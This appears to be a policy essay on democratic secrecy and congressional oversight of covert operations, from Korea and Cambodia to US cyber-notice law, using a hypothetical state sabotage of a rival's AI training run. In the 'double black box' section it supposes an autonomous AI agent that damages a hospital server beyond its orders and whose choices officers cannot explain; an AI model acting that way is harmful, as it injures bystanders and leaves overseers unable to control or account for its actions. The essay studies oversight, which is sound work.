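National Intelligence Estimates went to the president, Cabinet-level officials and the National Security Council, but not to Congress. In May and June 1951, two Senate committees questioned MacArthur and the administration about widening the Korean War. The administration's witnesses warned that attacking China could bring in the Soviet Union. By then, Soviet pilots had been flying from Manchuria for about six months, and a senator who did not know this could not judge the warning properly. Knowing about the pilots might have made senators more cautious, because a strike on the Manchurian airfields would kill Soviet airmen, or bolder, because the Soviets had already joined the fighting without starting a world war.

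Some officials saw an advantage in keeping the decision away from Congress. A State Department memo that Preble quotes advised that the United States stay free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war.

Voters were in a worse position than senators. Korea was a central issue in the 1952 presidential election, and on 24 October Dwight Eisenhower promised to go there if elected. The public took this as a pledge to end the war. According to figures that Lineer cites, 67% of voters thought Eisenhower could handle Korea better, and 9% thought his opponent could. Three months earlier the intelligence agencies had concluded that the United States was in effect fighting the Soviet Union in the air, but voters did not know this when they chose a president.

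The silence also protected the administration's reputation. Truman had, according to Lineer, sent troops on the assumption that Soviet forces would stay out. The CIA still expected them to stay out in October 1950, but Soviet pilots entered combat the following month. Disclosing this would have risked a wider war and revealed that the president had misjudged the Soviets. An outsider can't tell how much each risk influenced the decision to stay silent.

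Secrecy also made the air war hard to evaluate. Even with the intercepts, American analysts could not tell how much of the enemy's improvement came from better Chinese pilots, because so many of the pilots were Soviet. Anyone who believed Vandenberg would not have known there was a question. The losses remain disputed. Soviet records credit Soviet crews with downing 1,097 aircraft, while accounts of the Soviets' own losses range from 110 aircraft and 319 pilots to 345 aircraft and 200 pilots. Truman wrote in a 1954 memo that "we whipped the Russian air force", but the voters who had paid for the war had not heard that Americans were fighting Soviet pilots.

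Eisenhower's administration kept the secret after the fighting ended in July 1953. When the UN debated atrocities against prisoners of war that December, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, accused Soviet officers of controlling the North Korean prison camps but did not address the wider Soviet part in the war. Lineer writes that the policy was to limit public knowledge to what returning prisoners would reveal anyway, and that the US ambassador to South Korea later urged full exposure without success. Fear of escalation is a serious reason for silence during combat, but a much weaker one for keeping the files closed for another half-century.

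### Hawks, doves and leaders' own interests

Truman's silence fits Carson's account of leaders holding back a hawkish public. Schuessler had studied the opposite problem, presidents who deceived reluctant publics into war, and asked what the two patterns together imply about democracy. One possibility, which Schuessler traced to the mid-century writers George Kennan and Hans Morgenthau, is that the public is too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish in wartime. Carson agreed that timing matters and added that secrecy is useful for many kinds of political problems. That flexibility makes oversight harder, because officials can justify secrecy by claiming that the public is either too dovish or too hawkish.

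Weeks objected that the leaders Carson describes think mostly about the national interest, whereas real leaders also want to stay in office. A democratic leader who intervenes secretly risks looking weak while the secret holds and being accused of subverting checks and balances if it leaks. Weeks noted that the book contains few covert interventions by democracies, and that these usually accompanied a larger public effort. The one significant exception was American aid to Afghan rebels from 1980, when a war-weary public was unlikely to push the president into a conflict anyway. She also suspected that autocracies might be more willing to take risks and better able to keep secrets. If so, the link Carson found between escalation risk and secrecy could partly reflect the type of government.

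Carson conceded that looking weak is a real problem for leaders, one the book does not develop, and suggested how they might reduce it. They can take a restrained public role and hide the riskier part. They can also brief a congressional committee behind closed doors, which shows hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than is publicly visible. The president would be using such a briefing to manage legislators as well as inform them. Carson also addressed the type of government, replying that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman had all used covert intervention, and that Nazi Germany and the United States had both kept quiet about a rival's covert intervention.

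### Laos and Cambodia

During the Vietnam War, the United States secretly bombed Laos and Cambodia. America's enemies knew who was bombing them, so the secrecy mainly hid the bombing from the American public and its representatives.

The United States and North Vietnam both signed a 1962 agreement to respect the neutrality of Laos, but North Vietnam kept troops there and denied it. The CIA armed a force made up largely of Hmong soldiers, and American aircraft dropped about two million tons of bombs on the country between 1964 and 1973. Carson treats the early part of this campaign as the covert side of President Johnson's war in Vietnam, where the riskier operations took place. Secrecy let both sides keep fighting in Laos without openly abandoning the agreement.

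Congress learned about the American role in the war in Laos gradually. A Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington held closed hearings in October 1969. In March 1970, President Nixon acknowledged part of that role and said that no American stationed in Laos had died in ground combat. Reporters soon discovered that an Army captain had died in an attack there a year earlier, and the White House had to correct the statement.

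In March 1969, Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, near the border with South Vietnam. A Defense Department report to Congress in September 1973 listed 3,875 sorties by B-52 bombers and about 109,000 tons of bombs in the secret phase, which ended in May 1970. Military staff had kept two sets of records. Major Hal Knight, who had supervised a radar crew in South Vietnam, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973 that he had burned papers showing the true targets and reported false ones inside South Vietnam. The committee had received classified figures that omitted the Cambodian raids, so the deception extended even to people responsible for overseeing secret activities.

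Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later defended the secrecy with an argument much like Carson's. He said that North Vietnam would not protest, because it denied having troops in Cambodia, and that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would tolerate unannounced raids on the bases but would have to object if Washington announced them. Historians still dispute how far Sihanouk consented.

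Fear of American doves explains the secrecy in Cambodia at least as well. When Nixon openly sent ground troops there in April 1970, protests closed hundreds of colleges, and Congress later barred money for American ground troops in the country. Exposure might have pushed Truman to fight harder in Korea, but it would probably have pressured Nixon to stop. The secrecy in Cambodia therefore kept from voters a choice they might well have made.

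Secrecy also hid the results of the bombing. After more than a year of raids, American troops entered some of the same border areas to attack the bases that the bombers had failed to destroy. With the true figures, Congress could have asked what the raids had achieved. The *New York Times* had reported the bombing in May 1969, but the government did not confirm it and the story drew little attention. The official inquiry came four years later, a few months before Congress passed the War Powers Resolution. As in Korea in 1951, an unconfirmed newspaper report gave the public and Congress little to act on.

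### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. Secrecy had kept the plan from people inside the government who might have found its faults.

The invasion plan depended on how firmly Castro controlled Cuba. In December 1960, intelligence analysts judged that the internal opposition was too weak to pose a major threat to him. But the planners, who worked in the CIA's operations branch, did not ask the agency's analysts to assess the invasion, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to let his department's intelligence bureau examine it. According to the CIA's internal history, the planners' own task force concluded in a November 1960 paper that even a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men could not succeed unless the Defense Department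 took part.

The need for deniability weakened the plan militarily. Kennedy thought a landing near the town of Trinidad would be too conspicuous, so the CIA moved it to the more isolated Bay of Pigs, where swamps cut the exiles off from the mountains. He then cancelled an air strike planned for the morning of the landing, largely to protect the United States' denial of involvement, which few people believed. In June 1961, an inquiry led by General Maxwell Taylor found that officials should have recognised by about November 1960 that the operation was too large to run covertly.

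Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, completed a separate review that October. He faulted the agency for not having people outside the project appraise it objectively. The operation's managers disputed his findings, and the public could not judge between them until the CIA released the review in 1998.

More consultation might not have stopped the Bay of Pigs invasion. Senator William Fulbright argued against it in a meeting with Kennedy, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in writing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan without blocking it. Kennedy heard these views and went ahead. The excluded analysts could have given him stronger evidence that the plan would fail, but he might not have listened.

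### How often covert regime change succeeded

The Bay of Pigs was one of many failed American attempts to change a foreign regime covertly. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled a list of American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, including 64 covert ones. Preble reports that more than 60% of the covert attempts failed, which means at least 39. Most of the 64 did not stay covert, and in 44 of them the United States supported authoritarian forces.

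These figures weaken the argument that voters can safely leave covert action to better-informed officials, since those officials chose operations that usually failed. But the figures don't show that secrecy caused the failures. In a separate review for ISSF, O'Rourke asked at what point the greater burdens of acting openly make a mission infeasible. If leaders act covertly where they would not dare invade, their covert missions may be harder than their open ones. Regime change is also more ambitious than sabotage, which can succeed just by breaking a machine.

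Exposing failures did not reliably lead to better decisions. Honest evaluation requires someone with the power and motive to act on the facts, as well as the facts themselves. Every Cold War president except Gerald Ford authorised regime change somewhere in the Western Hemisphere, even though many of the earlier failures were public. Preble blames the temptation to do something, and doubts O'Rourke's more hopeful view that Washington eventually learned from the record.

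Secret participants also distort research that compares many wars. The misrecorded datasets Carson meant include Militarized Interstate Disputes and Correlates of War. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often direct combat between nuclear-armed states leads to general war. If the data omit the Soviet Union from the Korean War, the researcher misses more than two years of such combat that did not lead to general war, and may overestimate the danger. Dan Reiter and colleagues have begun to correct the data.

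### The missing comparison

Historians cannot test how the Korean War would have gone if the Soviet Union had announced that its pilots were fighting. The closest they can come is to compare covert interventions with open ones, but these differ in more than secrecy. Reiter pointed out that the military task affects whether a state intervenes covertly or openly. The Soviets could hide some fighter regiments, but China could not have hidden an army large enough to drive UN forces out of North Korea. If small interventions are both easier to hide and less provocative, covert interventions will look safer even where secrecy did not make them safer.

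Weeks added that leaders create some of the risk when they decide to widen a war, so whatever made them take that risk may also have made them choose secrecy. Carson answered, correctly, that opponents and third countries shape the risk too, but this does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

Carson's four main wars also all stopped short of a general war between the major powers. Studying such wars can show how leaders tried to prevent escalation, but not how often such attempts failed, because wars that escalated would not be among the cases.

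The archives are also uneven. Reiter noted that half a century after the Vietnam War there was still no official account of the Soviet intervention and no reliable estimate of how many Soviet troops took part or died. For Korea, most of the Soviet revelations have come from pilots, so historians know little about how Moscow's leaders planned the operation. The American files are fuller, and democracies may seem to rely on secret war more than they really do because they release more of their files. Reiter cited research suggesting a similar bias in the study of terrorism, where scholars underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism because authoritarian states hide attacks on their own soil.

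Selection bias also affects estimates of success rates. The Bay of Pigs led to official inquiries because it failed publicly, but a less visible operation might never have prompted one. Suppose O'Rourke's 64 covert cases include 39 failures, and that 20 more operations remain unknown. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 46%, if all 20 succeeded, to 70%, if all 20 failed.

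## Law and the record of legislative oversight

After the secret wars in Asia, Congress passed laws that require presidents to tell some legislators about hidden operations abroad. The agency that carries out an operation largely determines which legislators learn of it and whether they learn before or after it happens.

Suppose the American president wants to delay a training run at a private company in a rival state. The plan is to break into the data centre's control software and make processors fail at random, so that the company's engineers blame faulty hardware. The United States intends never to admit its role. Either the CIA or Cyber Command, the military's force for cyber operations, could carry out the operation.

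| Type of operation | Who in Congress learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action with ordinary notice | The House and Senate intelligence committees | Before it starts |
| Covert action with restricted notice | Eight congressional leaders | Before it starts |
| Covert action without advance notice | The House and Senate intelligence committees | Afterwards, "in a timely fashion" |
| Military cyber operation | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards if it counts as sensitive, otherwise at a quarterly briefing |

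None of these legislators can veto the operation. Under the U.S. Code, a president does not need the intelligence committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity, and the rules for military cyber operations give the other committees no veto either.

### If the CIA does it

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* applies because the United States wants to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. The president must first approve a finding, a document stating that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency significantly involved and specify whether outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, will help. In an emergency, the president can decide first and produce the written finding within 48 hours, but can't approve an operation that has already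 happened. No agency may spend money on the operation until there is a finding.

The president must then report the finding to the two intelligence committees before the sabotage begins. Their members can object and demand documents, including the legal basis for the attack. Their main leverage is control over funding, which takes effect slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the CIA generally starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already filled. Members who disliked the sabotage could refuse to refill the reserve the following year, but a six-week operation would be over by then.

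If the president decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests require it, only the "Gang of Eight" sees a covert action finding. This group consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members are told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing to restrict it.

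Critics complain that the eight leaders can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. A leader told of a plan to sabotage a rival's AI programme would have to judge whether it might start a war, and whether it would slow the rival down, without consulting experts on data centres. Supporters reply that the leaders can still raise concerns with the president and use the budget to press those concerns. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service could not say whether presidents had generally kept to the conditions for restricted notice.

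The president can also withhold advance notice altogether, but must then inform both full committees and explain the delay. The statute does not set a limit in days for informing them.

The U.S. Code also requires the executive to tell the committees about significant failures. Committee members may therefore be the only people outside the executive who could challenge a claim that the sabotage had delayed the rival by a year. The statute also forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or politics. The CIA could plant a false story in the rival state about faulty processors, but not one meant to mislead American voters. The provision does not prevent officials from staying silent.

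### If the military does it

The covert action statute exempts "traditional" military activities, and in 2018 Congress decided that secret military cyber operations would count as traditional. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* calls these operations clandestine but defines them as ones the government does not intend to acknowledge publicly, so many of them are covert in the ordinary sense. If Cyber Command's sabotage fits the definition, the president needs no finding and the intelligence committees get no advance notice.

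To qualify, an operation must serve one of several military purposes. One is to deter or defend against attacks on the United States, which would be hard to claim if the foreign company had attacked nobody. Another is to carry out a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". A government lawyer could read that last phrase very broadly. A sceptical committee lawyer could answer that slowing a private company's research is not a military task, but only if the committee knew about the operation.

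A separate rule in the U.S. Code requires written notice to the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a country the United States is not openly fighting and carries at least a medium risk of consequences such as political retaliation or unwanted detection. Sabotage of a major AI project would surely carry such a risk, but the Defense Department itself assesses the risk.

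The department could also argue that no notice was due, because the 48-hour rule covers operations "against a foreign terrorist organization or a country" and the sabotage was against a company. A companion rule may close this gap, because it requires notice within 48 hours whenever the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, regardless of the target.

If the processors failed over six weeks, the department could also argue that the 48-hour notice period began only when the operation ended. Cyber Command might have broken into the network a year earlier to prepare. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the 48-hour rule did not change the oversight of some preparatory operations of this kind. Congress has since rewritten the rule's definition, but notice still depends on whether the military intends a "cyber effect". The foreign company might discover the intrusion and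 treat it as the start of an attack before anyone in Congress knew about it.

The two sets of rules also send information to different committees. The intelligence committees might know that the CIA was spying on a rival's AI company, while the armed services committees knew that Cyber Command had damaged its data centre. A legislator would need both facts to judge how provocative American policy had become.

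### How the rules arose

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto. As Jacobson (2026) explained for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities, and must report within 48 hours of doing so. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in an emergency, unless Congress approves. A president would probably argue that the resolution doesn't cover remote sabotage of a foreign data centre, because it puts no troops near the target and so involves no hostilities.

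The first law on covert action was the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which required the president to approve each CIA covert action personally and report it to Congress. The Congressional Research Service traces the law to press reports that the CIA had spied on the American antiwar movement, and to growing awareness of the agency's war in Laos. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the CIA had plotted to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders. It could not establish whether presidents had authorised the plots, because officials had spoken in euphemisms and kept few records. It is much harder for a president to deny authorising an operation after signing a finding that approves it. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

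Restricted notice dates from 1980, when President Carter hid an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran from the intelligence committees until it had failed. Most members reportedly understood his reasons. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, worried that the White House distrusted it. He suggested telling a smaller group next time, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

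The Iran-Contra affair tested the new rules. In 1985 and 1986, officials under President Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profits to help rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had barred military aid to the rebels, and raised more money for them from foreign governments. Reagan signed a finding meant to approve a shipment that had already taken place, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the document. In January 1986, Reagan signed another finding, which directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the arms sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

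Congress tightened the statute in 1991. It banned retroactive findings and required findings to be in writing and to say whether outsiders would provide funding, all of which address things that Reagan's officials had done. But better drafting can't fix another problem that Iran-Contra exposed. Officials already had a duty to notify Congress, and they ignored it for months without any legislator noticing.

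### The 2018 cyber directive

In August 2018 President Trump replaced Obama's directive on offensive cyber operations with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Obama's directive had required the White House to coordinate the agencies' views before an attack. The Pentagon's general counsel later said that NSPM-13 allowed the president to delegate authority for time-sensitive operations to the secretary of defense. In a secret conflict over AI, the directive could determine whether the State Department can warn about retaliation before Cyber Command acts.

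John Bolton, the national security adviser, announced the change because he wanted adversaries to know of it, but the White House would not show Congress the directive itself. Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019) reports that leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee had been asking for it since February of that year. Representative Jim Langevin, who had served for nearly two decades, could not remember a White House withholding such an important document. Key senators were less troubled. Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, said he was comfortable with the briefings and did not need to see the document.

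The House voted to demand the directive, and the defence law that Trump signed in December 2019 required the administration to provide it. MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy* reports that disclosure took more than 17 months. Langevin said that reading the directive made him more confident that the government had proper checks. He also asked for measures of success beyond the number of operations, since Congress could not otherwise tell whether the operations were working.

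Legislators could fight to see NSPM-13 because Bolton's announcement had made it a shallow secret, one whose existence is known but whose contents are not. The dispute concerned the rules for attacks rather than any particular attack. Under the theory of second-order publicity, citizens should be able to debate these rules, but even their representatives had to wait to see them.

Another presidential memorandum, from August 2026, covers cyber operations by private firms against foreign criminals. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a legal commentary, explains that firms need written government approval and compares the process with NSPM-13. If a president extended this approach to operations against rival AI projects, the 48-hour rule would not cover a firm's attack, because the rule applies only to the armed forces. The covert action statute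 might still require a finding.

### Disputes over notice in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent disputes over notifying Congress concerned open military attacks, but similar officials would decide whether to report a secret attack. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Jacobson reported that the administration told Republicans but not Democrats beforehand, while the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) reported that the eight leaders received no notice of the 2025 strikes. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the administration told nobody in Congress in advance.

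Trump said legislators might have leaked the plan. PBS's *Coons, Rubio disagree on whether Congress should've been consulted before Maduro ouster* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the mission depended on several conditions coming together in a very short window. Senator Tom Cotton compared the raid to an FBI arrest, which Congress does not hear about beforehand either. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the fear of leaks "an excuse for secrecy", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer presses Republicans critical of Venezuela attack*.

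The next attack weakened the argument that briefing Congress risks leaks. In late February 2026 Rubio gave the Gang of Eight an hour-long briefing on Iran, and he telephoned seven of them the night before the United States and Israel struck. This is only one case, but it suggests that a president can usually tell a few leaders in advance about even a major surprise attack.

The covert action statute did not govern the Maduro raid, because the government never meant to hide its role afterwards. The main legal complaint was that Trump had not consulted Congress as the War Powers Resolution requires. A letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) also suggested that some agencies may have broken their legal duty to keep Congress informed of their preparations for regime change.

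Some legislators said they had received too little information and that some of it was false. The Intercept (2026) reported that Rubio and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress before a House vote in December 2025 that they were not preparing to target Venezuela. Representative Pat Ryan later accused Rubio of lying in a classified briefing. Lawfare reported that, after the raid had begun, the administration told the eight leaders that the president's constitutional powers covered the raid and that it had been too sensitive to discuss.

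Intelligence sharing with lawmakers also proved easy to interrupt. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of the director of national intelligence after the June 2025 strikes and again after Maduro's capture. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Legislators therefore had less information when they had to judge the president's actions.

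Ryan could compare what he had heard with what happened because the raid was public. A legislator whom officials had misled about sabotage of a foreign AI company would see only that a model was late, and so would voters. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that almost three-quarters of voters surveyed called the war with Iran a major influence on how they voted. Voters could punish the president's party for that war because they knew about it.

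### Does oversight constrain presidents?

Two studies of the Cold War suggest that Congress can restrain covert action despite having no veto over it. PoliSciData's *When Secrecy Fails* summarises the earlier one, by Gregory Smith (2019), which compared covert operations begun by the CIA with American uses of military force. Presidents were significantly less likely to begin covert operations under divided government, when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. Smith also found no sign that presidents replaced open force with covert action.

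After the 1975 reforms, the constraint differed less between divided and unified government. Smith attributes this to the minority party now having much the same information as the majority. If so, the change of party control after the 2026 election may do less to deter secret operations than it would have in the 1950s.

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, doubt that party control explains much about the use of covert regime change. Eisenhower used it heavily while Democrats held both the House and the Senate. Formal rules don't explain the timing well either. Covert regime change became less common in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before the main reforms, and surged again under Reagan, when many of the new rules were still in place.

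Nedal and Schramm argue that attention from legislators restrains covert action, because a president has more reason to expect exposure and criticism when many legislators talk about it. They measured attention by using computer-assisted analysis of the Congressional Record to find how often legislators discussed covert action in floor speeches. They preferred speeches to hearings because hearings need committee staff, who became much more numerous after the mid-1970s, and because a majority party can block hearings that might embarrass its president. The researchers then compared attention with the number of covert attempts at regime change, and used archives to trace decisions about Angola, Central America and Afghanistan. They concluded that attention had a significant constraining effect independent of formal rules and party disputes.

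Legislators' attention can constrain a covert operation even when they support it. In the 1980s many legislators supported American aid to the Afghan rebels, but their interest made the operation harder to keep secret. Legislators who loudly favoured sabotaging a rival's AI projects might similarly make a president more cautious about doing it covertly, though perhaps more willing to do it openly.

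Party control changed only a few times during the Cold War, so the habits of one or two presidents could influence Smith's result. The effect of legislators' attention is also hard to isolate, because the Vietnam War made legislators more suspicious and may independently have made presidents less willing to intervene. The archival evidence helps because it can show what officials feared when they decided. But both studies' findings may not apply to cyber sabotage. An attempted coup requires agents and money over months or years and often becomes public, while a small team could corrupt a training run without causing any public event for legislators to discuss.

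Amy Zegart, whose work Nedal and Schramm discuss, is more pessimistic about Congress. She argues that legislators gain little electorally from becoming experts on intelligence and find it hard to use the budget against the agencies. An AI rivalry might increase the electoral reward for expertise, since voters care about AI, but a legislator still can't campaign on a classified success.

Oversight may also help a democracy's security. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that citizens are more willing to support a secretive security policy if they trust that someone will eventually expose abuses. He found that democracies with stronger legislative powers to investigate, freedom of information laws and press protections did better in international disputes. If Colaresi is right, a government that weakens oversight to win an AI rivalry may lose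 some of the public support it needs to compete. His comparison can't establish that oversight caused the success, because well-governed countries may be better at both oversight and international disputes. Nedal and Schramm add that Colaresi himself doubts that strong institutions can always deter abuse, since leaders learn to avoid exposure.

Britain relies more heavily on review after the event. Its Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament, and the prime minister nominates the candidates. Under a 2013 law, the committee can generally examine an operation on its own initiative only if the operation has ended and is of significant national interest. If Britain sabotaged a foreign AI company, the committee would have no right to hear of it in time to object. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from the committee's reports and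 influence when they are published. The committee sent a report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election.

### The double black box

The American rules assume that officials understand their own operations well enough to describe them. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI undermines this assumption. Classification already prevents outsiders from seeing how the executive makes national security decisions. Officials who rely on AI systems whose reasoning they can't inspect may not understand those decisions either.

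Suppose Cyber Command officers tell an AI agent to slow the foreign company's training run, and the agent decides which machines to attack. It also damages a server that a hospital uses. The 48-hour notice might accurately report what the officers ordered but omit the damage to that server, because they don't yet know about it. If a committee later asks who was at fault, the officers may not be able to explain why the agent chose that server. Deeks also warns that autonomous cyber tools on opposing sides could escalate a clash into armed conflict without any person deciding to.

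Deeks proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, writes that the statute would restrict how the executive uses such systems, require reports to Congress and notice of certain AI decisions, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Deeks would also create a joint congressional committee on AI, whose permanent staff could supply the expertise legislators lack.

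Patel thinks the reports would improve on current practice but doubts that the covert action model fits. A president signs a finding for a particular operation, whereas an AI system may run continuously and make thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted reported. This objection is stronger for permanent cyber defence than for a planned act of sabotage, which still has an identifiable beginning and someone who approved it. Patel also questions whether legislators could interpret any technical information they received.

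Deeks acknowledges that legislators may not want to look closely, because both parties believe the United States must win an AI competition with China. The statute would also apply only to the American government's use of AI, not to attacks on other countries' AI in general. It would cover an AI agent that sabotaged a training run, but not human hackers who destroyed the same run.

### Remedies short of full disclosure

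Closed briefings are the quickest remedy, and the only one here that can bring in elected outsiders before an attack, but they do little to show whether officials are telling the truth. Congress could improve them by letting the leaders take notes and bring a cleared technical adviser, and by having the intelligence and armed services committees briefed together. Each additional person would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but a small staff team would probably be worth that risk because leaders can do little to oversee an operation they don't understand.

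Inspectors general can check whether what officials say is true. Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after Iran-Contra. The inspector general can read files that legislators do not know exist, and could check, while the answer still mattered, whether the sabotage had delayed the rival's model. The CIA's director can block an inquiry to protect vital security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. The larger weakness is that the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 across the government in January 2025. Patel recommends that Congress set minimum staffing for agencies' internal overseers and have them report directly to the relevant committees. She also supports Deeks's proposal for an expert board within the executive branch that would have access to classified information and be independent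 of the agencies it reviews.

Timed declassification eventually lets the public judge an operation, but usually far too late. Under the current executive order, American agencies must automatically declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions for sensitive ones. Even a legal duty to publish can take decades to work. In 1989 the State Department published an official history of American relations with Iran that left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress required the department's official history series to be thorough and accurate, and to cover events within 30 years, but the volume on the coup did not appear until 2017.

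The 180-day rule for restricted findings applies the same idea much faster, although it widens access only within Congress. Congress could add a later stage at which every member could read the finding.

Congress could also require the government to publish its legal reasoning before it disclosed any operation. Patel points out that Congress has already required declassification reviews for significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The redacted opinions have helped the public understand how some surveillance programmes work. A similar review could reveal whether government lawyers think Cyber Command may sabotage a foreign AI company without a presidential finding. The published opinion would not have to name a company or confirm an attack, and voters could reject the lawyers' interpretation before anyone acted on it.

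## Survey experiments on secrecy, denial and retaliation

Defenders of secrecy assume that people who learn of an attack will push their leaders to hit back. Critics often assume that people will object when they learn what their own government has done in secret. Historical cases can't properly test either assumption, but a survey experiment comes closer. Researchers give people versions of a short story that differ in one detail, such as whether the attacker admits responsibility, and compare their answers. Because each person is assigned a version at random, a clear difference in the answers almost certainly comes from that detail.

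### Denying an obvious attack

In September 2022, 954 American adults read a fictional news report about an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the report, independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Some respondents then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the rest read that the minister had denied involvement. All rated four possible American responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, air strikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating a stronger preference for escalation.

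The denial lowered the average score by nearly 14 points. Support for air strikes fell by 22% and support for war by 19%, although everyone had read the same evidence against Iran. The denial calmed people even though the attack was nominally covert, in the terms used for A and B.

The researchers tested three explanations for the fall in the preference for escalation. The first is uncertainty, since some people believe the denial, or at least doubt the evidence, and don't want to punish the wrong country. The second is reputation. A country can't ignore an open admission without looking weak, whereas a denial gives it a way to hold back. The third is insult, because people may feel less humiliated by an attacker who tries to hide. The researchers estimated that uncertainty accounted for 32% of the fall, concern for reputation for 22%, and insult for 10%.

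These shares are less reliable than the overall effect, because the researchers randomised the denial but not people's feelings about it. Respondents also chose a response before answering questions about Iran's guilt, so someone who disliked the idea of war might have expressed more doubt to justify that choice.

A second experiment, with 477 people, used Qatar instead of Iran as the accused country. The effect of denial was about 50% larger than with Iran, and uncertainty accounted for 60% of the effect, probably because people find a denial from a friendlier country easier to believe.

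The third experiment, in July 2023, gave 492 people much stronger evidence against Iran. They were told that sailors had identified the ships, the American government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence services and independent journalists had found signs that Iran's leaders ordered the attack. The effect of denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size. It missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, though it would have passed a looser one. Denial still reduced support for condemnation and sanctions, but it made no reliable difference to support for air strikes or war.

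So denial helps most when the evidence is weak. If B's security service published a convincing forensic report on the sabotaged training run, A's denial would probably do little to calm B's public. If the report offered little evidence, the denial might work well, but largely by persuading some of B's citizens that A was innocent. Much of the public's restraint would then depend on a mistaken belief about who attacked them, and the same mistake would prevent them from judging their government's response.

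A similar experiment found no reliable effect on support for escalation. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) discusses unclaimed coercion, in which a state hurts an adversary to signal its resolve but denies involvement or says nothing. Pischedda and Cheon asked people in the United States to imagine an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. In the scenario, Russia had warned of unpredictable consequences if the deliveries continued, and intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but couldn't rule out an accident. Support for an air strike or a war against Russia did not differ significantly between people who read that Russia had claimed responsibility and people who read that it had denied it.

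Denial may still have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. The attacker's identity may explain why the result differs from those of the tanker experiments. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and many Americans would oppose bombing it whatever it said about the explosion, so support for war is already low and a denial can't reduce it much. The researchers who ran the tanker experiments warned that the effect of denial might be smaller with a stronger attacker. A conflict over AI would most likely involve major powers, so the Russian scenario is the better guide. Fear of a large war might then restrain B's public even if A admitted the sabotage.

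Pischedda and Cheon also found that the denied explosion had less power to make the other side give way. A government that sabotages a rival as a warning, as MAIM proposes, would therefore weaken that warning by denying the attack.

Even the larger effect in the first tanker experiment would not offset much extra aggression. Suppose again that an open attack on an AI project has a 5% chance of causing war, so that two of them carry an overall risk of 9.75%. If denial reduced the risk in proportion to the 19% fall in support for war, each denied attack would carry a risk of 4.05%. Two denied attacks would be safer than two open ones, but a third would more than cancel the benefit by raising the overall risk to 1 − 0.9595³, or about 11.7%. Public support for war is only a rough guide to the chance of war, though, and an attack that B's public never hears about might be much safer than one that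 A merely denies.

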